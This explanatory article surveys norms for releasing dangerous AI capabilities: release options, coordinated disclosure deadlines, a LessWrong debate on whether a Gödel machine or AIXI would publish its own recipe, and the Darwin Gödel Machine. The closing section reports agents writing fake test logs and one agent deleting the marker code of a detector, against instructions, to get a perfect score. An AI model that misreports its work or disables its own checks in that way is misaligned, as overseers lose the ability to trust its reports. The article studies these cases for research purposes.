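# Norms for releasing potentially dangerous AI capabilities

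## What it means to release a dangerous AI capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm if people misused it or if the system acted on its own. The usual example is finding and exploiting flaws in software, because a system that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank's security staff can find the same flaws for a thief. Release means giving people outside the developer any form of access to the system, from a chat window on a website to a full download. A developer can also keep the system for its own use or share it only with chosen outsiders.

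There is no common standard for which of these a developer should do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, compared the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found that one company could freely publish, with minimal testing, a model that another considered too dangerous to publish. Several large developers have written frontier safety frameworks, company policies that specify which capabilities trigger particular tests, safeguards or limits on release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object that these policies cover whether to deploy a model but not how to release one that passes and still has dangerous uses.

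### Methods, code and trained systems

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights, and computers powerful enough to run the model, can use it without paying that development cost.

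The holder of the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages or to medical note-taking, but it can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Many people call such models open source, but most come without the training code and data, so outsiders can run and alter them but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

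A developer can publish more than a model's weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, separates access to the model itself from the components that help outsiders judge its risks and the components that help them build their own copy. Test results and descriptions of the training data help outsiders judge risks, as do system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, abilities and risks. A developer can publish a system card without giving anyone the model. A technical paper, the training code and the training settings help outsiders build a copy.

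Someone who reads about a method in a paper still has to write the code, gather the data and pay for the computing. Published code saves them the programming, though how much this helps varies. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body that has drawn up guidance on publication, notes that code for training on a single graphics chip carries much less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds. A trained model saves them all of this work. A paper may therefore greatly help a well-funded rival but be of no use to a criminal without a data centre, who would gain far more from the trained model.

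Developers have tried to publish part of a system and hold back the harmful part, with poor results. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either get no text from it or find a substitute for the missing code online and get all its replies, including the offensive ones. Shevlane thinks "how to" information generally has this problem, because recipients either know too little to use it or know enough to use it for any purpose.

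### The range of release options

Solaiman arranges the options along a gradient from fully closed to fully open. In simplified form:

| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still monitor | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or an announcement | All use, since the users are its own staff | Everything |
| Selected partners | Access for vetted people or organisations | Use on its own servers, but not what partners pass on | Any partner's access, unless the partner holds the weights |
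| Hosted service | A website, an app or an interface for other programs (an API) | Requests, and the accounts that send them | The model, its filters, the rules and any account |
| Downloadable weights | The model file | Almost nothing | Later versions only |
| Weights with code and data | The file and the means to rebuild it | Almost nothing | Later versions only |

Internal use, or internal deployment, gives the developer the most control and outsiders the least knowledge. At the extreme, only a small group knows the system exists, even though it may be doing important work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. The document's research priorities include infrastructure to inform outside authorities of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds.

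How well sharing with selected partners works depends on their discretion, because they can lend out passwords, share screens or, if they hold the weights, send the file on. This kind of sharing is a defender-first release when the partners protect software or other systems and get the model before everyone else.

A hosted service keeps the weights on the developer's machines. Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements like this, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, monitors and can withdraw. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what. For its language model GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction are meant to stop users from altering the model or building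 an equivalent without the restrictions. These are harder to make complete because a user can train a new model on the original's answers, so developers limit the number of requests. Use controls are incomplete too, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

A developer that releases downloadable weights relies on a licence to restrict their use, but can rarely enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Developers can also build some protection into the model itself. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data makes a model ten times more resistant to malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training do, though it may weaken useful abilities.

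A developer can also move along the gradient over time. Staged release means publishing smaller or more restricted versions first and the full system later, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The Partnership on AI also lists releasing on a date fixed in advance, or after an event such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Any schedule depends on keeping the unreleased system secure. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

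### Three harms

Misuse by people is the most discussed harm. Someone with access uses the system for fraud, sabotage or worse, and the risk depends on who has access and how well the safeguards work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. But one capable group can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others, so this barrier gives less protection than it seems to.

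An AI system can itself act harmfully without anyone intending it, either through ordinary malfunction or by escaping human control. Open weights make some of these accidents more likely, because users who fine-tune a model on harmless data sometimes weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. Keeping a system internal does not eliminate these risks, since the system can still do damage from the developer's own network.

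Release also does harm by spreading the ability faster to rivals, who may take less care. They can learn from a paper, code, a hosted model's answers or stolen weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the best-resourced attackers. Even the news that something is possible can help a competitor, and the Partnership on AI says developers may need to hold back such announcements.

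A precaution against one of these harms may not prevent another. Closely monitoring a hosted service limits misuse by customers but does little to affect how the system behaves when the developer's own staff run it. A detailed paper may be of no use to ordinary criminals but still save a rival laboratory a year of work.

### Why release is asymmetric, and what withholding costs

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas it can still release a model it has withheld. Websites that host the model can delete their copies, which deters casual misuse, but anyone who saved the file can run it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a corrected version, while the operator of a hosted service can fix a fault for all users at once. Published papers and code are equally permanent. Shevlane thinks this irreversibility matters because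 nobody forecasts a technology's effects well, and because the effects change as other tools and users appear.

Developers who are unsure how dangerous a model is have a good reason to wait, because they can still publish it later but can't undo a release. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. The argument is weaker when people can already do the same harm with other tools, because the marginal risk of the release is then small. The argument also leaves out the harm that delay can cause. If a hospital's technicians would have used the model to fix a security flaw in March, releasing it in June is too late to prevent an attack in April.

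Withholding a model's weights makes the model less useful to others. Open weights let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, let poorer research groups build on expensive work, and let defenders adapt a model to their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. Withholding also limits outside scrutiny. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, and the samples it chooses to show may make the system look better than it is. Independent researchers with the weights can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and some research into how models work internally requires the weights. As a partial substitute, Shevlane suggests that researchers send their analysis tool to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the results, though outsiders then have to trust the developer to run it honestly.

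Solaiman's first objection to restricted access is that it concentrates power. Few companies can build such systems, and if they also decide alone who may use them, their interests and cultural assumptions shape the technology for everybody else. Shevlane has two replies. Open release lets people use the technology but gives them no say in the rules for its use. Wide availability also often helps those who are already strong. Anyone can buy handcuffs, for example, but they mainly serve the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Publishing weights would therefore not by itself spread power evenly. These replies do not show that developers will choose well, and Shevlane looks to government regulation or independent bodies for that. The Partnership on AI adds that a company may present the protection of its trade secrets as responsibility. Outsiders will struggle to tell the difference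 if they cannot examine the model for evidence of danger.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day custom

The norm that AI developers borrow most often is coordinated disclosure, which comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, then publishes the details after a deadline that gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. Announcing the flaw immediately would inform attackers as well as users, while keeping quiet would leave it open to the next person who finds it. Landolt and colleagues draw on an earlier economic model by Arora and colleagues to explain the deadline, which should be long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry.

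Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, popularised the custom of giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. From 2021, the team followed the rule in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. If a vendor issued a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. If no patch came, the team published on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor had nearly finished one.

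The delay helps defenders because they have more to do than attackers. Both must find the flaw, but an attacker then only has to write an attack, while a defender has to write, test and ship a patch and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues name three conditions for the custom to work: attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before somebody else finds it, and working backwards from the patch to an attack must take longer than installing the patch.

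AI has weakened all of them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it, all within six weeks. With a language model's help, Anand also turned patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experienced engineers days.

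Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero gave up its previous disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. The team now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in large numbers, has moved faster. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Fixed deadlines were never universal, and OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's timelines open-ended by default.

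Shorter deadlines do not get flaws fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers will "burn out and give up".

The norm for disclosing software flaws is harder to apply to AI models themselves than to the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* stays close to the original norm by proposing that developers tell one another about significant risks in their models and the remedies they have found. The norm is harder to apply to deciding when to release a dangerous model. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it. The Partnership on AI asks whom a researcher should notify about a system that makes realistic fake video,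 when the weakness lies in human eyesight and no vendor can patch it. To find the right people, the researcher may have to announce what they want to keep quiet, and vetting those people invites complaints of gatekeeping. The norm fits best when the dangerous capability is attacking software, because defenders exist and can use a head start. Landolt and colleagues argue that the timing decision now falls to the laboratory that owns the model. But a security researcher's deadline ends in publication whatever the vendor does, while a laboratory that withholds a model has no deadline unless it sets one.

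Every decision about whether to release a dangerous capability raises the question of what prudence requires of a developer that cannot foresee how people will use its system or what rivals will do in the meantime. Theorists have tried to describe perfectly rational agents, which always take the action with the best expected result, but people disagree about whether such agents are a useful standard for human developers and the systems they build. A more practical question is what minimum competence a developer should have to show before it releases anything at all.

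## Would a rational machine publish its own recipe? The Gödel machine dispute of 2011 and 2012

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, argued over whether someone who discovered how to build a dangerous general-purpose model should publish the method, years before any developer had such a model to withhold. The argument began with *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an email interview by forum member XiXiDu with a computer scientist who works on self-improving machines. XiXiDu was writing to AI researchers to find out how seriously they took the risks.

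One question was whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly, meaning provably safe for people and their values, before trying to build a general AI. Schmidhuber replied with a passage from an earlier paper, arguing that attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed" because somebody will post working code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the AI tries to maximize. Many users would then give their copies different goals, some of which would conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good. Schmidhuber made the same prediction in 2012, in a journal symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on runaway machine intelligence.

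The commenter jimrandomh agreed with the prediction but was shocked that Schmidhuber had stopped there. He argued that if posting the recipe would have these results, whoever finds it shouldn't post it. He suspected that academics find refusing to publish literally unthinkable, and thought this could be very dangerous. XiXiDu offered to put the point to Schmidhuber in another email. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, advised caution because researchers who received unwelcome criticism from laypeople might turn against the whole subject.

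In 2012 another LessWrong commenter replied to the prediction by citing Schmidhuber's own invention, the Gödel machine. The commenter wrote that a Gödel machine would never post such a recipe, and asked why humanity can't meet that minimal standard. Judging this reply requires knowing what a Gödel machine does and what a rational agent could gain or lose by publishing.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

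*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software that share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which takes in information and acts on the world. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

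The designer also supplies axioms, statements that the machine may use in a proof without proving them first. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, which events bring rewards or costs, what the designer knows about the environment, the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own starting code. A last axiom sets out the utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the expected sum of all future rewards:

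$$u = E\,[\,r(t) + r(t+1) + \dots + r(T)\,]$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at the present time step $t$, $T$ is the machine's last time step, and $E$ is an average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probability.

The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. It works in rounds, doubling its effort each time, and short programs get the largest share of the time. These programs can add a line to a proof only if the line is an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines or a direct reading of the machine's own memory, so an invalid step cannot get in. Each program can also propose replacement code. The machine is looking for a proof that ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

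$$u(\text{switch to the new code at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{keep the present code at time } t_1)$$

If the machine finds such a proof before time $t_1$, it waits until $t_1$ and then hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything else, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the theorem is the value of keeping the present code and continuing to search, so it includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. A machine that proves the theorem has therefore proved that it should not wait for something better. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the machine's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can plan the details on the way.

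The utility function is also part of the code, and the machine may change it only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. If a user rewards a machine for proving mathematical theorems, switching to the goal of winning at chess would normally mean fewer theorems, so the machine would find no proof for the switch. For Schmidhuber's prediction, this means that a copy of the code would normally keep the goal its first user gave it, however many times it rewrote the rest. The owner of one machine could not count on the others adopting better values as they became more capable.

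Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore improvements that would work but have no proof. One can construct environments in which it never proves any rewrite useful. Practical difficulties are at least as serious. In *The Singularity*, a reply to the symposium, Chalmers was wary of Schmidhuber's claim that AI research was nearly there, because implementations of the Gödel machine lagged so far behind the theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 kept the name but replaced the proofs with experimental tests.

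### AIXI and whether it would copy itself

The best-known mathematical model of a perfectly rational learning agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Unlike a Gödel machine, AIXI does not rewrite itself. It starts out with the best possible method and needs unlimited computing power to use it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified formula, which is easier to read in two parts. The first part picks the action:

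$$\text{action in cycle } k \;=\; \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k,\,r_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{o_{k+1},\,r_{k+1}} \dots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m,\,r_m} W \times R$$

The second part gives the weight $W$ of each possible course of events:

$$W = \sum_{q \text{ that fit}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program $q$ fits if, when $U$ runs it on the actions of cycles 1 to $m$, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards of those cycles.

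| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $k$ and $m$ | The present cycle of action and response, and the last cycle of AIXI's life |
| $a_k$ | The action AIXI takes in cycle $k$ |
| $o_k$ and $r_k$ | The observation and the reward that the environment returns after that action |
| $\arg\max$ | "Pick the action that makes everything to the right as large as possible" |
| $\max$ | The value of the best action at a later cycle |
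| $\sum_{o_k r_k}$ | A sum over every observation and reward that might follow |
| $R$ | The total reward from cycle $k$ until the end |
| $W$ | The combined weight of all the programs that fit |
| $q$ | A computer program that might describe how the environment works |
| $U$ | A universal computer, which runs $q$ on AIXI's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| $\ell(q)$ | The length of program $q$ in bits |
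| $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | The weight of program $q$, which halves with each extra bit |

The sum $W$ represents AIXI's beliefs. It includes every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, and gives shorter ones more weight. A program of 10 bits starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one of 20 bits with about 1 in a million. AIXI learns by dropping the programs that a new observation contradicts. It plans through the alternating maximums and sums, which cover each action, every response to it, the best next action after each response, and so on to the end of its life.

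*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence. The measure is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. Brute-force approximations exist, but they need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

Hutter (2012) comes closest in this literature to the LessWrong question when he asks, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, whether AIXI would replicate itself in a society of such agents. He answers "likely yes", if AIXI believes that clones or descendants are useful for its own goals. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because AIXI maximises the reward that arrives at its own input. Hutter elsewhere imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain whose reward depends partly on its battery charge. Two such robots sharing one charging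 point would compete for it even though they ran the same formula. An exact copy can therefore be a rival, unless somebody arranges the rewards so that one robot gains when the other does.

Hutter also doubts that the goals people first choose would last in a population of such agents. Agents that seek computing resources would get more of them and spread while others died out, until most of the society competed over resources. This is close to Schmidhuber's claim about survivors, and it gives any agent that already has an advantage a reason not to help create such a population.

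### What publishing costs the agent that does it

The 2012 reply is strongest as a claim about expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a machine has the only copy of the recipe. If it keeps the recipe, it has a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal. If it publishes, 20 others build equally capable machines with different goals, and only one of the 21 can succeed. Its chance falls to 1/21, or about 0.048.

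Let $V_K$ be the value of success after keeping the recipe and $V_P$ the value of success after publishing it, and let failure be worth nothing. Publishing is the better choice only if

$$\tfrac{1}{21}\,V_P > 0.9\,V_K, \quad \text{which means} \quad V_P > 18.9\,V_K$$

So publishing would have to make success about 19 times as valuable. It might add some value, since other people could improve the code, but a factor of 19 is a lot to expect from that, which makes the commenter's "never" a fair description of this case.

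The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though, as a few changes show:

| Situation | Chance of success if it keeps the recipe | Chance of success if it publishes | How many times as valuable publishing must make success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal rivals | 0.90 | 0.048 | 18.9 |
| 2 equal rivals | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 20 rivals, but the publisher has a long head start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
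| 20 equal rivals, and a 95% chance that someone else publishes anyway | 0.09 | 0.048 | 1.9 |

The first machine's head start was a weak point in Schmidhuber's position. In the interview, Schmidhuber said there was a high chance that in the next few decades an AI could improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or days. The commenter loup-vaillant thought this contradicted the picture of many competing AIs, because with such fast improvement the first machine should be far ahead before anyone has finished downloading the code. David Krueger later replied that this depends on the speed of improvement, since the world is big and a machine without physical means could run into many practical obstacles. Publishing the recipe is most dangerous to its owner when improvement is slow enough for others to catch up.

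### When a rational agent would publish

An agent loses little by publishing to others who want the same thing. In the example with 20 equal rivals, suppose a rival's success is worth a fraction $s$ of the agent's own. Publishing then has an expected value of $1/21 + (20/21)s$, which exceeds 0.9 only when $s$ is above about 0.895, so the recipients' goals would have to be very close to the agent's. A company sharing code among its own offices might meet this condition. Someone posting to the public internet can't control who downloads the code, and the code in Schmidhuber's prediction lets each user choose the goal.

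An agent may also show its code so that others can trust it. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each program does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point. But if each program can read the other's code before it moves, an owner can submit one that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both owners submit this program, both programs cooperate and get 3 points. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

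This is a narrow exception to the claim that a rational machine keeps its code secret. The other party in the example already has its own program and gains no new ability from reading the agent's. The agent also needs to reveal only the part of its code that decides how it will treat the other party, not the method for building a self-improving machine, and it can reveal that part privately. The main difficulty in practice would be convincing the other party that the agent is running the code it shows.

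### What the two models can represent

A Gödel machine can reason about publishing its own code, because its axioms describe that code and the computer it runs on. Whether it reaches the right answer depends on its other axioms. If these contain nothing about people who download programs and build rivals, the machine cannot prove that publishing the code is a mistake.

Another problem with the word "never" is that Schmidhuber requires a proof only before the machine rewrites itself. Posting a file is an ordinary action, and the machine's initial problem solver chooses such actions without proving anything. A Gödel machine that began with a careless problem solver could publish its own recipe right away. The proof searcher would stop this only if it proved in time that a more careful policy was better. The theory guarantees that the machine's changes to itself are improvements by its own standard,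 which is weaker than guaranteeing that it always acts rationally.

A deeper difficulty is that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, and nothing that happens there can overwrite how it chooses actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. AIXI can output any text, including its own formula, and predict the rewards that will follow, but it has no concept of the text as a description of AIXI.

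AIXI's predictions would also fail in a world that contained its equals, which is the case that matters here. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from one side, and no computer can approximate AIXI itself that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, though it can represent a world full of weaker imitators, which are the only kind anybody could build. The question of whether AIXI would publish its recipe and so create 20 equal rivals is therefore partly ill-posed, because AIXI could not represent the result.

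Researchers have tried to repair this. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version called reflective AIXI, whose possible worlds include machines as powerful as itself, so it could at least consider a future with equal rivals. But it still has unlimited computing power, and self-improvement mainly helps agents that have too little, so it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement. Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler version, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this version fails to learn even an environment that just repeats its last action back to it, though they don't know whether it would ever choose those actions.

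### Why humanity does not behave like one machine

In the original paper, Schmidhuber asked whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines and answered, "We do not know. We think they better be." Even if each person were one, humanity as a whole would not be. A human author suffers only part of the harm from publishing and receives most of the credit, whereas the machine in the expected-utility example suffers all of the harm.

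Researchers build careers on published work. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that firms do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. Publishing therefore isn't irrational for the author or the firm. Humanity can't meet the machine's standard because nobody decides on its behalf whether to publish.

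The last row of the table shows how this can lead to publication even when every author would prefer that nobody published. If an author sees a 95 per cent chance that someone else will post the recipe, keeping it secret raises the author's chance of a good outcome by only about 0.04, which a modest personal benefit could outweigh. If the author sees a 20 per cent chance, secrecy adds about 0.68, and few career benefits would outweigh that. Schmidhuber's prediction could therefore be self-fulfilling, because an author who believes it has less reason to hold back. A shared norm against publishing gives each author more reason to hold back, since they can expect the others to do the same.

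A norm of secrecy still works only if everyone who has the recipe follows it. As more groups find the recipe independently, it becomes more likely that the most optimistic of them will publish it and so decide for all the others, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Chalmers thought it probably inevitable that someone would eventually produce a system more intelligent than people and leave it unconfined. That is close to Schmidhuber's premise, but Chalmers concluded that it would be better if the first such system were benign, so a careful developer could still do useful work. Secrecy would give that developer time to get the first system right.

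Another contributor to the symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed enforcing restraint with an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building others until the risks were better understood. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but expected it to come too late, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, an ordinary system one level more intelligent would probably exist.

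### Secrecy and the monopolist

Participants in the 2012 discussion also objected that secrecy favours a monopolist, which is a more extreme form of Solaiman's worry about concentrated power. The expected-utility calculation does not protect against this. In the example, the machine keeps its recipe secret because that gives it a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal, and the calculation gives the same result whether the goal is to cure diseases or to rule the world. A rational machine's secrecy is therefore evidence that it is pursuing its goal competently, but not evidence of whether other people should welcome that goal.

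The commenter's minimal standard is self-interest. That would be enough for humanity as a whole, which has nobody else to harm except animals and perhaps its own machines, but it is not enough for a single company or government. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* describes the two dangers as misuse from below, by members of the public who get hold of a powerful system, and misuse from above, by the narrow group that controls one. The textbook defines a singleton as a single AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all people, and the conditions it lists as making one more likely include a monopoly over development and very fast improvement. The machine in the example would do best by staying silent under those same two conditions.

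In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found that AI safety researchers were divided over how open the field should be, and thought the fear of concentrated power was justified. But if Schmidhuber was right about what would follow publication, publishing the recipe would be a poor remedy, because it would replace one group that might choose bad goals with a contest that rewards whichever goals lead to acquiring the most resources. People who fear a monopolist could instead ask for outside control over the group that has the recipe, which would address their fear without creating the contest.

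Bostrom, like Solaiman, treats openness as several separate choices. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. Over the longer term, openness about safety techniques and goals still looks beneficial, but openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives.

In the Gödel machine argument, publishing is harmful because the new machines have other goals. Bostrom's concern would remain even if every competitor had good intentions. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If publication reduces the lead to a month, a developer that does the tests will lose to one that skips them. Openness therefore raises the chance that no developer can use a safety method that causes delay or limits performance and still win the race.

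jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, guesses that open models slow the race, if they affect it at all, and supports this with a simple model of how much customers value an AI for a given training expense. Customers who can use a decent free model will pay only for what a better one adds. This limits what companies can charge and can make the next expensive training run less attractive. The argument is plausible for companies that compete for customers, but weaker for the recipe in Schmidhuber's prediction, where whoever finishes first gains control over resources without needing to sell anything.

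Bostrom's separate treatment of goals also helps with the problem of trust. A developer or a machine can disclose its goals while keeping its method secret. This gives outsiders some of the reassurance that shared code provides in a program equilibrium, without creating new rivals, but only if they can verify the stated goals. A developer's own announcement does not allow them to do so.

Bostrom thinks the decision to publish may depend on whose interests count, even when people agree on the facts and the probabilities. People alive today would benefit from the medicines and wealth that faster progress could bring, and many of them won't live to see the results if progress is slow. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will care much less about a ten-year delay and much more about any increase in the risk that those generations never exist.

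## Self-improving code that was published: the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025)

In May 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia published the code of a program that rewrites itself. They called it the Darwin Gödel Machine because it keeps the self-rewriting of Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proofs with trial and selection. The release resembles the event Schmidhuber predicted in that anyone can download the program and give it a different measure of success, but the program improves only the software around a language model, not the model itself.

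### How the program improves itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which is a language model connected to an ordinary program. The program gives the model instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and processes its answers. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a deliberately simple agent with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. They kept the language models frozen, so every gain had to come from changes to the program.

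Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. In one of the two main experiments, the strongest children went on to a total of 200.
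5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child with a low score can therefore stay in the archive and become a parent later. The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few working children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by its number of children plus one. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 25 per cent and has none gets 0.25. The system is two and a half times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

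This helps because some changes improve results only after later changes are made. In one experiment, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them.

The loop depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at reprogramming itself. The agents cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests.

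### What it gained

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had built tools for viewing files line by line and replacing single passages. They had also started trying a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

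Picking the highest scorer from many agents exaggerates the gain, because some agents do well by chance on the tasks used to pick them. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

Tests under new conditions are better evidence. When the researchers connected the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had not used in the search, the starting agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

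The researchers also tested one version without self-improvement, in which the starting agent made all the changes, and another without the archive. Both did worse than the full system. In the first, gains tapered off after the early rounds, which suggests that the full system's agents became better at improving agents.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The best agent only matched the leading open-source agent of the time and scored below the best closed-source ones. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate software around them to do well on such benchmarks.

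### Precautions, a gamed score and the release

The team ran all agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with time limits and restricted network access. Agents could change only their own code. The archive recorded each change, and people monitored the changes. The team did not use the evolved agents on real software projects.

Some agents still reported work they had not done. In one case described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent wrote a fake log of its code passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the model's input, and the model then treated the tests as passed.

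The researchers tried to fix this with the same self-improvement loop. They had the program write markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. An agent could earn up to 2 points, one for avoiding detected imitation and one for using tools every time it called the model.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting imitated tool use from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector could not find any.

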